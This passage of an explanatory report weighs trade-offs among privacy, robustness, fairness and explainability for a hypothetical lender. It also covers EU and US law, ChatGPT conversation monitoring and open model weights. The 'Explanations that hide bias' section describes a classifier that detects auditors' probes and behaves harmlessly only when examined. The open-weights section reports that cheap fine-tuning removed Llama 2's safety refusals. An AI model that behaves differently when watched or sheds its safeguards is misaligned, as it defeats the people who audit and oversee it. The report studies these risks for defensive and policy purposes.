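*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six defences against evasion. The attacker guessed that an image was in the training data if the model classified it with enough confidence. Half the images were in the training data, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the attacker was right 57.4% of the time against an ordinary model and 75.7% against one with adversarial training. The adversarially trained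 model correctly classified 96% of the training images when they were altered to fool it, but only 47% of altered images it had not seen before.

Models with stronger protection against evasion leaked more information. The attacker's accuracy was 66.5% when Song and colleagues trained a model to resist changes a quarter as large, and 72.4% when they trained it to resist changes half as large. These figures assume a well-informed attacker, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold that worked best.

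On photographs of 38 people's faces, all six defences increased the risk, raising the attacker's accuracy from 56% to between 64% and 76%. On pictures of clothing, the three defences that come with a proof of robustness lowered the attacker's accuracy from 57% to 53% or less, because the models with these defences had fitted their training data poorly and so leaked little information about it. These results are more mixed than Song and colleagues' conclusion, which Cresswell repeats, that all six defences increase the risk.

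The effect of private training on security is less clear. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that privately trained models were generally easier to fool. In the most striking comparison, an evasion attack, which slightly altered handwritten digits to make the model misread them, succeeded 19.1% of the time against an ordinary model and 95.3% against a private one. Cresswell gives these figures as success rates for membership inference, but in the original paper they are for evasion.

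The 95.3% is also an extreme case. It comes from one of three models that Boenisch and colleagues chose to demonstrate gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless for planning an attack. Such a model looks secure in tests that rely on gradients, although other attacks still work. With less noise and a tighter cap, the same attack succeeded 21.6% of the time, hardly more than against the ordinary model. When the attacker could make larger changes, the attack succeeded less often against this private model (70.9%) than against the ordinary one (83.2%).

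Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, found that private models can be at least as robust as ordinary ones. Their robustness depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the parameters at each step. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for models that all have the same privacy guarantee (ε = 2).

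| Learning rate | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.4 | 75.5 |
| 1/64 | 89.5 | 81.0 |
| 1/16 | 91.8 | 78.9 |
| 1/4 | 92.5 | 58.3 |
| 1/2 | 92.7 | 27.0 |

An engineer who looked only at accuracy on unaltered images would choose the last row, which gains about 3 points over the second row but loses 54 points under attack.

The best ordinary model in the same test scored 79.6% under attack, slightly below the best private one. In another comparison, Bu and Zhang report a 9-point lead for private training. The smaller lead is probably the better estimate, because that comparison uses the most robust learning rate for each method.

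The two papers' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. Boenisch and colleagues also found large differences between models with the same privacy guarantee. When they raised the cap on gradients from 1 to 10 and scaled the noise to match, the attack's success rate rose from 21.6% to 86.9%. A lender that trains privately therefore needs to test several settings against attack, since it cannot tell from the value of ε which are safe.

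### Security and fairness

A classifier's decision boundary is the line where it switches from one answer to another. Adversarial training and fairness constraints can move this line in opposite directions.

Suppose a model uses a single reading to sort cases into two equally common classes. Readings average −1 in the compact class, with a standard deviation of 1, and 1 in the spread-out class, with a standard deviation of 2. The model assigns every reading above a cut-off to the spread-out class, and an attacker can shift any reading by 0.2.

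*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) derives the best cut-off for each of three aims. The error rates in the table follow from those cut-offs.

| Aim | Cut-off | Errors in the compact class | Errors in the spread-out class | Cases in which an attacker can reverse a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 0.24 | 10.8% | 35.2% | 4.0% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 0.39 | 8.2% | 38.1% | 3.7% |
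| Equal error rates | −0.33 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 5.0% |

Readings in the compact class cluster around −1. Making the model more resistant to attack means moving the cut-off away from this cluster, so that an attacker can push fewer readings across it. This adds errors in the spread-out class, which already had more. Equalising the error rates means placing the cut-off two-thirds of a standard deviation from each class's average, measured by that class's own standard deviation. That moves the cut-off towards the cluster and brings more readings within the attacker's reach.

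The example treats the classes themselves as the groups to protect, which keeps the mathematics simple. In lending, the classes would be people who repay and people who default, and each would include people of every race.

Tran and colleagues found a similar effect in neural networks trained to predict ethnicity from photographs of faces, a task they consider ethically flawed and used only as a demonstration. When they penalised the networks for unequal error rates between ethnic groups, the rate at which an attacker could reverse correct answers rose by up to 9%. Limiting the loss from any single example reduced the conflict, because badly misclassified examples then shifted the decision boundary less towards other examples.

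In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of adversarial training using CIFAR-10, a dataset with the same number of pictures in each class. The table shows error rates for an easy class and a hard one.

| | Cars | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered pictures | 1.8% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered pictures | 6.1% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary training, under attack | 100% | 100% |
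| Adversarial training, under attack | 34.3% | 82.7% |

Adversarial training roughly tripled the model's errors on unaltered pictures of both cars and cats, but in absolute terms it added 23.5 mistakes per 100 cats and 4.3 per 100 cars. The disparity was clearer under attack, where the training protected about two-thirds of the cars but only about a sixth of the cats. The model therefore lost more accuracy on cats and also gained less security on them.

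Xu and colleagues warn that uneven protection could affect groups of people as well as classes such as cats and cars. A face recognition system with adversarial training, they say, might protect some ethnic communities less well than others. Researchers are still working on the problem. *GF-Score* (2026) proposes a way to measure the disparity, lists several adversarial training methods meant to even out protection between classes, and cites a finding that accuracy under attack can differ by more than 30 points from one class to another.

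A lender that reports only its model's average accuracy under attack could miss such a gap between groups. It could find the gap by attacking the model with equal numbers of applications from each group and comparing how often the attacks succeed.

### Explanations that reveal training data

An explanation gives an outsider more information about the model than the decision alone. One common type gives the gradient of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how much a small change in that feature would change the output. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) found that these explanations can reveal a lot about which records were in the training data, because they contain information about where an input lies relative to the decision boundary.

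Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant a probability p of repaying, calculated with the standard logistic formula. The gradient for a feature with weight w is then

w × p × (1 − p)

If w = 0.5 and the model assigns a 99% probability to the applicant repaying, the gradient is about 0.005. At 70%, the gradient is 0.105, which is 21 times as large. Even if the lender keeps these probabilities secret, the size of the numbers in the explanation reveals the model's confidence. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so an attacker can use the explanation for membership inference.

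Other kinds of explanation also leak private information. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports that two elaborate gradient methods generally leaked less than raw gradients. It also cites a case in which a simple model built to explain a black box was more vulnerable to membership inference than the black box. According to *DeepLeak* (2026), attackers have used explanations to infer people's race and gender, and reconstructed private inputs from Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP reports.

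The lender might prefer methods such as LIME, which query the model with altered copies of an application. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that such methods resist membership inference better than gradient methods, partly because the copies differ from real data. That difference can also make the explanation less accurate. The review also cites evidence that better explanations tend to leak more, as one would expect if quality and leakage both depend on how much an explanation reveals about the model.

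Private training should help, because its guarantee also covers explanations computed from the model alone. Some methods also use real records, as SHAP does if its reference group consists of actual applicants. The guarantee covers those records only if the method protects them separately.

However, private training can make the explanations worse. Cresswell cites tests by Saifullah and colleagues in which DP-SGD severely reduced the accuracy of explanations across many kinds of model and data. Private training also doesn't protect the applicant who receives the explanation, because her application was not in the training data. The lender could add noise to the explanation to protect her, but then she might get different reasons each time she asked.

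### Explanations that hide bias

The previous attacks came from outsiders, but an organisation can also manipulate explanations of its own model to deceive an auditor. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build a classifier that discriminates by race while both explanation methods attribute its decisions to innocuous features.

1. The dishonest vendor trains a detector to tell real applications from the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP create. Some copies are easy to spot because they describe impossible applicants.
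2. When an application looks real, the classifier applies the discriminatory rule.
3. When an application looks artificial, the classifier applies a harmless rule.
4. LIME or SHAP sees mostly the harmless rule, and reports it as the explanation.

Slack and colleagues fooled both LIME and SHAP on several real datasets, including the COMPAS data on reoffending. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the COMPAS result and found that some combinations of the two methods were substantially better at detecting the hidden bias. A vendor who knew which combination an auditor used could try to design a classifier to fool that as well.

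An auditor can check more dependably by comparing refusal rates between groups, because the classifier still discriminates on real applications even though the explanations conceal it. But this comparison requires data on applicants' race, which the lender may have avoided collecting to protect their privacy.

Explanations can also mislead when everyone is honest. Cresswell cites research by Dai and colleagues in which explanations of neural networks often described the model less accurately for some groups than for others. If the lender's staff rely on explanations to catch mistakes, they will catch fewer for those groups, even if the model is equally accurate for everyone.

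An accurate explanation can also help an attacker. When a lender tells a refused applicant that an extra 30,000 of income would have been enough, that figure gives an honest applicant a target but also shows a fraudster how much income to claim on the next form. Checking salaries with employers would let the lender keep giving the explanation.

### Experiments on several concerns at once

Most of these experiments measured only two properties, so a fix that looked harmless might have damaged a third. Stanford HAI describes a broader test by Kemmerzell and Schreiner, who trained image classifiers on four sets of facial photographs. They applied fixes for one concern at a time and measured the effects on fairness, privacy, explainability, robustness and accuracy.

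| Fix | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Privacy | Explainability, fairness and accuracy, the last by up to 33 points |
| Training for fairness | Fairness, but only on the dataset with the greatest imbalance between groups | Explainability and robustness |
| More varied training images | Robustness, explainability and accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

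No fix improved everything, but the side effects differed greatly in size. Adding varied images did much less harm than the other fixes, so it would be sensible to try first in a similar system. On three of the four datasets, fairness training worsened explainability and robustness without improving fairness, which suggests that an organisation should check whether a fairness gap exists before trying to close it.

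Evidence about language models is thinner. Stanford HAI gives only one example in its discussion of trade-offs, a comparison of 11 models by Cecchini and colleagues. GPT-4 scored highest on robustness (0.91 out of 1) and accuracy (0.67), while Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic replies (0.98). Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxicity.

This comparison shows that a buyer cannot judge a model by one score. It doesn't show that making a model safer makes it less accurate or less robust, because the models came from different developers and differed in size, training data and much else. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after safety training to establish that. A good toxicity score can also mislead by itself, since a model that refused every request would never write anything toxic.

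Before-and-after comparisons exist for some narrower changes. Cresswell cites work in which further training on a specific topic, intended to align a language model with human values, weakened the model's safeguards and made it easier to jailbreak. In another case, training meant to stop a model from making things up made it worse at declining questions it could not answer.

If the lender trained its assistant further on its own loan products, it should repeat the developer's safety tests, because the developer's published scores describe the model before the lender changed it.

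### Fixes that help with more than one concern

Differential privacy gives some protection against poisoning because it limits the influence of every record, including a fraudster's. But the limit loosens with each record the attacker controls. If ε is 1 for a single record, it is 10 for a group of ten, which rules out very little. Private training could therefore weaken an attack that used one or two false loans, but it would guarantee almost no protection against a fraud ring with hundreds.

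Privacy and robustness guarantees also share some mathematics, since both limit how much a small change in the input can alter the output. Bu and Zhang point out that some provable defences against evasion use the tools of differential privacy, treating the pixels of an image like the records in a dataset. But a model with one guarantee does not automatically have the other, so the lender would need evidence for each.

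Adversarial training can make image classifiers easier to understand. It makes them rely less on patterns too faint for people to notice, and the features that remain often look more meaningful to a person. Cresswell warns that this benefit does not extend to every kind of data, and that in some fields adversarial training makes explanations less accurate. The lender, whose data is a table of incomes and debts, should test for the benefit rather than assume it.

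Collecting more data on a group that the model predicts badly may help with several problems. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that accuracy on the rare digit depended on how many examples of it were in the training data, whether or not the training was private. With more past loans from the minority, the lender's model should make smaller errors on that group, so clipping would remove less of the group's influence. There would also be less need for corrections that make the model memorise individual borrowers. But the lender would have to gather and store more personal information about the people it was trying to treat fairly.

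## When legal and policy duties pull against each other

Some conflicts in responsible AI arise from an organisation's duties to different people, and better algorithms would not settle them. A lender may have to check its credit model for racial bias even though the law restricts its use of data on race. It must also give reasons to the applicants it refuses, although its scoring method may be a trade secret. Developers of chat assistants face similar dilemmas when they scan private conversations for signs of danger or decide how much of a model to publish.

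### Sensitive data for bias tests

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data: data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Exceptions apply, for example, when the person gives explicit consent or when a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that age and gender are not on the list. A lender can therefore compare refusal rates for men and women much more easily than for ethnic groups.

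Article 10 of the EU's AI Act imposes the opposing duty. Providers of high-risk AI systems must look for biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Most credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk. For its credit model, the lender is both a provider, which is roughly an organisation that develops a system, and a deployer, which is one that uses it. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) points out that many methods of tackling discrimination assume an organisation already holds sensitive data, which it may lack because of the GDPR's ban.

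Article 10(5) of the original AI Act was a compromise that would have let providers process special categories of data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only for high-risk systems, as *It's complicated* (2025) explains. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but six days earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus, replaced it with a broader Article 4a.

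Article 4a gives the same permission to providers of high-risk systems and extends it to their deployers, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The lender could therefore use it to test its chat assistant as well. Six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms.
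- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary, according to National Law Review. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement reinstated that standard.

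These conditions protect applicants, but they could make testing harder. A lender that relies on Article 4a may be unable to give an outside auditor its data on ethnicity, and might have to run the auditor's tests itself. If the lender deletes the data after correcting one model, it may have to collect them again for the next one.

The lender has been permitted to use Article 4a since July 27, 2026, but the duty in Article 10 will not apply to credit scoring until December 2, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that testing remains optional for systems outside the high-risk class. The GDPR's ban is still in place. A wider proposal to change the EU's data and privacy rules was moving separately through the legislature in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

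### Estimating race instead of asking

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but its regulations generally bar them from asking about race when someone applies for credit other than a mortgage, such as a car loan. For mortgages, a separate law requires lenders to collect and report the applicant's race.

Regulators and companies often fill the gap by estimating race from surnames and addresses. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe the usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For a person with surname s living in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

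P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ_r′ [ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) ]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, P(g | r) is the share of the group's whole population who live in that area, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose there are two groups, and 60% of people with the customer's surname belong to the first. Her area is home to 0.01% of the first group and 0.04% of the second. The two products are 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 and 0.4 × 0.0004 = 0.00016, so the chance that she belongs to the second group is 16/22, or 73%.

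American regulators used estimates of race in a case against Ally Bank in 2013 and in several other car loan cases up to 2016. Critics doubted the estimates were reliable enough to support actions with such large consequences.

Even fairly accurate estimates can hide a gap. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of the majority and 40% of a minority. Of the applicants BISG labels as minority, 80% really are, and of those it labels as majority, 95% are. The measured refusal rates would be

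- 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 20% = 36% for the supposed minority;
- 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 40% = 21% for the supposed majority.

The true gap of 20 points would appear to be 15. This calculation assumes that mislabelled applicants are typical of their group, which is often false. *STRATA* (2025) cites research in which BISG often labelled minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as white. If a lender also refuses those applicants less often, the people left in the minority category will have a higher refusal rate than the minority as a whole, and the gap will look too large. Xin and colleagues found distortions in both directions when they compared estimated race with the race North Carolina voters had reported. In a study of small-business lending cited by *STRATA*, such errors biased the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

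Estimating people's race without their knowledge also raises a privacy problem. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes how LinkedIn tries to limit it. Only about 6% of the site's American members had stated their race or ethnicity, and they may differ from other members, so LinkedIn combines their answers with BISG estimates for everyone else. One internal team handles the data on race, and another handles the results of the AI system under test. The teams exchange encrypted data and decrypt only the group totals. Differential privacy helps conceal who answered the survey, LinkedIn does not store anyone's estimate, and members can opt out.

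This protects members from curious colleagues, but it doesn't remove BISG's errors. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is untrue if, for example, Asian Americans called Kim are concentrated in Los Angeles's Koreatown. Estimation also might not avoid the European ban, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 can cover data that reveals a sensitive characteristic indirectly.

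Organisations can also look for bias without any group labels. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* uses a tool that searches for clusters of people whom an algorithm treats unusually, though someone then has to work out what each cluster's members have in common. To measure a known risk such as racial discrimination, asking people their race under strict safeguards seems better than guessing it, provided enough people answer. An American lender that also sells mortgages could at least check its estimates of people's race against the race recorded on its mortgage applications.

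### Reasons owed to a person, and secrets

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dun & Bradstreet replied that its method was a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would compromise a trade secret.

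The company had told the woman little more than that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court handling the case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy. A court-appointed expert thought that to check the result she needed the mathematical formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of other people's scores.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman had a right to an explanation of an automated decision about her, but not necessarily to the formula behind it. The company had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data clearly enough for her to understand which data it had used and to contest the decision, even if the system was complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement,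 because most people could not understand them. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, might be enough.

The court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. A country cannot decide in advance that trade secrets always take priority.

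This ruling considerably reduces the conflict, because the explanation a refused applicant can use is rarely the formula a company wants to hide. But explanations can still reveal part of the formula. In the lender's two-feature score, the refused applicant could have passed with either one fewer missed payment or an extra 30,000 of income. Anyone who sees both counterfactuals learns that the two changes are equivalent in the score, and a competitor with enough such explanations could work out the whole formula. The ruling concerned trade secrets and other people's data, so it did not decide how much a company may withhold to avoid helping fraudsters.

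Courts are still working out how much companies must disclose about credit scores. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that a German court ordered the credit agency SCHUFA to explain the individual factors behind a customer's score of 85.96%. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that the general economic statistics behind a score are not personal data, so people have no right to them under the ordinary access rules. The court did not decide whether the right to an explanation might require a company to disclose them.

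The GDPR right covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a loan applicant may not have it if a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing the lender's score. Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes the decision. According to the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, it entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

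Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, but its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the article. An applicant could argue that credit scoring is already on the Act's list, while a lender could answer that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply.

### Protecting users against their privacy

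OpenAI has made two promises about ChatGPT that can conflict. Under its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), the company discloses user data in response to government requests only through valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. Under *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), it also notifies the police on its own initiative when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". To find such conversations, it has to examine many that contain no threat.

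Automated systems first scan users' messages and behaviour. Trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the alert, ban the user, or refer the case for deeper investigation. The company says it limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality.

OpenAI's policy seems to have become firmer. In August 2025, it wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. By April 2026, it said that it does notify the police of imminent and credible risks, and that its criteria are flexible because a user may not mention a target, a method or a time. Flexible criteria should catch more people who are planning violence, but probably also more who are angry or writing fiction.

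The first announcement angered many users, as Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism. Briefly's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* summarises the objections. Reviewers may misjudge a conversation, and the company has to work out where a user is before it can send help. Someone could also make threats while impersonating another person to get armed police sent to that person's home, known as swatting. Critics also warned that armed police can make a mental health crisis worse.

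Because real threats are rare, even an accurate scanner can flag far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a real plan for violence, and a scanner detects 99% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In 10 million conversations, it would find about 10 real plans and flag about 10,000 harmless conversations. Human reviewers can keep most of the harmless ones from reaching the police, but they have to read thousands of private messages to do so. Those flagged could include the lender's customer who was in danger herself and wrote that she was leaving her husband.

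OpenAI handles cases differently when users may hurt themselves. In 2025 it did not refer these cases to the police because the conversations were so private, according to TechIssuesToday. ChatGPT instead directs users to crisis services. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may alert the parent to signs of acute distress. It shares only what the parent needs to keep the child safe, and the parent cannot read the conversations. In April 2026, OpenAI also planned to let adults choose a trusted contact it could notify.

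Some monitoring is less intrusive. Hash-matching, one of OpenAI's tools, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material, so it reveals little about anything else, but it cannot recognise a new threat. Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) looks for patterns across many conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, then software groups similar summaries and a model describes each group. The system removes groups that are too small or too revealing before analysts see the descriptions. Analysts could learn that many users are asking for help with a new kind of fraud, but to warn the police about one dangerous person, someone would have to link the pattern back to an account, which gives up some of the privacy.

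Protecting children can also conflict with protecting privacy, because a company has to know which users are children. The eight states suing OpenAI accuse it both of failing to protect young users and of collecting children's data without proper consent. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a system to estimate age from how people use ChatGPT. If a user's age was in doubt, the system would treat them as under 18, and in some cases or countries the company would ask for identification. Altman acknowledged that this compromised adults' privacy but thought the tradeoff worthwhile.

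Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the system recognises 90 of them but also mistakes 5% of the 900 adults for children. It would miss 10 children and restrict 135 people, including 45 adults who might have to prove their age. A more cautious setting would miss fewer children, but more adults would be asked for proof. Any documents they provide then become a target for attackers. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said a breach at a supplier might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, which the supplier had used to review appeals about age.

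### Openness against misuse

Outside researchers can examine a language model most thoroughly when its developer publishes its parameters, also called weights, but so can people who want to misuse it. No general law requires developers to publish weights, but the AI Act encourages openness. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act exempts open-source models from the documentation duties unless they pose what it calls systemic risk.

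Some of the best evidence about how models fail depends on published weights. Cooper and colleagues measured how much text Llama 3.1 70B had memorised from a novel, which required calculating the exact probability the model gave to each passage. Researchers who tested whether the reasoning steps of Qwen models mattered had to alter the models' internal activations. Outsiders normally get neither kind of access through a company's website, so they would have to rely on the company's permission or its own reports, which often say little about training data.

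The strongest evidence on the other side is that people can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 on further training and reduced the model's refusals of harmful requests to about 1% on two tests, while the model kept its general abilities. A developer that hosts its model can block a user or correct a weakness, but one that publishes the weights cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

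How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the tools criminals already have. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (2024), in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting publication and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. Its conclusion concerned 2024 models, so it is weak evidence that publishing a much more capable model would be safe.

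The Digital Omnibus adopts a compromise for one kind of misuse. It adds a ban to the AI Act, applying from December 2, 2026, on certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system for this purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for how it releases the system. The European Parliament and Council specifically mention open-source releases.

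A developer can therefore still publish an image model, but must first make misuse difficult, for example by removing dangerous pictures from the training data. It will be hard to decide whether cheap further training counts as a "significant" modification. If it does, a developer could comply with the rule using safeguards that a hobbyist can remove. If it does not, few developers could safely publish a capable image model, because they would have to prevent changes made on other people's computers.

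Developers can also give selected outsiders more access than the public, as OpenAI did when it let outside researchers examine its records of the July break-in. This keeps sensitive details from attackers, but the company chooses who looks and what they may publish. The choice is easier for the lender's credit model, because a regulator can inspect it in confidence, whereas publishing the weights would help fraudsters plan applications and be of no use to most applicants.

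## Whether the conflicts can be removed

Better engineering cannot settle a conflict between legal duties, but it might remove many of the technical conflicts at once if they had a common cause. In *Position* (2026), Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues argue that fixes for fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability interfere with one another because developers seldom know which patterns in their data reflect stable causes and which are coincidences or the result of unfair treatment.

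### Staying the same under different changes

The argument has six steps.

1. Each agenda asks a model to behave the same way when something changes, a property called invariance.
2. The change in question differs from one agenda to another.
3. Training for accuracy makes a model use any pattern that helps it predict, including patterns that break under these changes.
4. A fix that suppresses every pattern connected with one change also removes useful information, which harms accuracy and sometimes the other agendas.
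5. To suppress only the harmful patterns, a developer has to know what causes what, and observational data generally cannot reveal this.
6. Developers therefore need causal knowledge to balance the agendas.

| Concern | What changes | What should stay the same at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The applicant's group | Her chance of approval |
| Privacy | One record in the training data | The trained model, very nearly |
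| Robustness | The setting, such as a new region or a recession | The model's accuracy |
| Explainability | An irrelevant detail, such as which branch took the application | Her score, which should still respond predictably to relevant changes |

Robustness here means coping with new settings rather than with attackers, and the argument leaves out safety.

The demands conflict only when a system must also make accurate predictions. A lender that refused everyone would treat all groups alike, learn nothing from any borrower's record and behave the same way in every region, but it would have no business.

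The proposed remedy starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Suppose a lender's model predicts default from income and district, and one group has lower incomes on average and mostly lives in one district. Income affects whether people can repay, but the district predicts default only because a factory there closed during the years the data cover. Penalising the model for unequal refusal rates would weaken its use of both features, whereas a lender with the graph could drop the district and keep income. The model would then be less likely to penalise the group for its address, and more likely to work elsewhere. It might also leak less about the people in its training data, since Binkyte and colleagues cite work by Tople and colleagues in which causal models resisted membership inference better than ordinary ones.

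Nobody can draw such a graph for everything a language model does. Developers can instead change a detail in the training examples, such as "he" to "she" in a request for a recommendation letter, and train the model to give equivalent replies. This encourages the right behaviour but gives a weaker guarantee than using a graph would.

### A simulated hospital

Binkyte and colleagues tested the idea on 6,000 invented patients in three hospitals. The models predicted whether a patient would return within 30 days of discharge. The researchers wrote the equations that generated the data, so they knew every cause.

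- Age group shifts a laboratory result by 0.8, and each unit of that result adds 1.5 to the score that determines readmission. This route is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the researchers classed it as legitimate.
- Age group also influences the type of insurance, and one type adds 1.5. They classed this route as unfair, along with a direct effect of age worth 0.2.
- Each hospital's policies add 0.2, 0.8 or −0.3, which they classed as legitimate.
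- Each hospital leaves a different mark on its images, averaging 0, 1.5 or 3.0. The mark has no effect on readmission.

The experiment compared five kinds of model, each trained on 70% of the patients and tested on the rest, with results averaged over five runs. The model built from the full causal graph used only the laboratory result and the hospital, and came first on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A model with partial causal knowledge came first on robustness, measured at a hospital absent from its training data. That model was trained on data from six hospitals, including four extra simulated ones.

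The fixes that addressed only one concern did worse. A penalty for unequal predictions between age groups reduced accuracy because it weakened the legitimate route as well as the unfair one. Adding noise to every feature also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer a patient's insurance type from the laboratory result.

A constructed dataset can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it occurs. Some of these results also follow from the set-up. The explainability score was the share of variation in predictions that came from the features the researchers had classed as legitimate, so a model with no other features scored a perfect 1.0 automatically. The fairness score measured how much a prediction changed with insurance type, and predictions cannot change in response to a feature the model doesn't use. Privacy also meant hiding insurance type, so dropping that one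 feature helped with both fairness and privacy.

The accuracy result is harder to interpret. The full causal model was the most accurate even though it did not use insurance, which is a cause of readmission in this simulation. It was also the only model that received the hospital's identity directly, which may have compensated for leaving out insurance. Binkyte and colleagues disclose most of these limits and call the simulation a proof of concept.

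### Unknown causes and contested routes

A real lender does not have the equations behind its data, and an educated guess about causes may not help. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) picked out the features that plausibly influence the outcome in 16 prediction tasks, in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all the available features were more accurate than models that used only the causal ones, both in the original setting and in a new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy in the new setting. Algorithms meant to discover causes from data either failed to run or chose features that did no better.

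This is strong evidence against expecting causal features to make a credit model more robust, since the tasks used tabular data like the lender's. It is less relevant to fairness, where a lender may want to drop a feature even though it predicts well.

Partial causal knowledge can still be useful when some data from the new setting are available. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for linear models. Suppose the lender expands into a new region and has many old loans from elsewhere but only a few from that region. It can train several candidate models on the old loans, each based on a different guess about which relationships will carry over, and use the new loans to choose between them.

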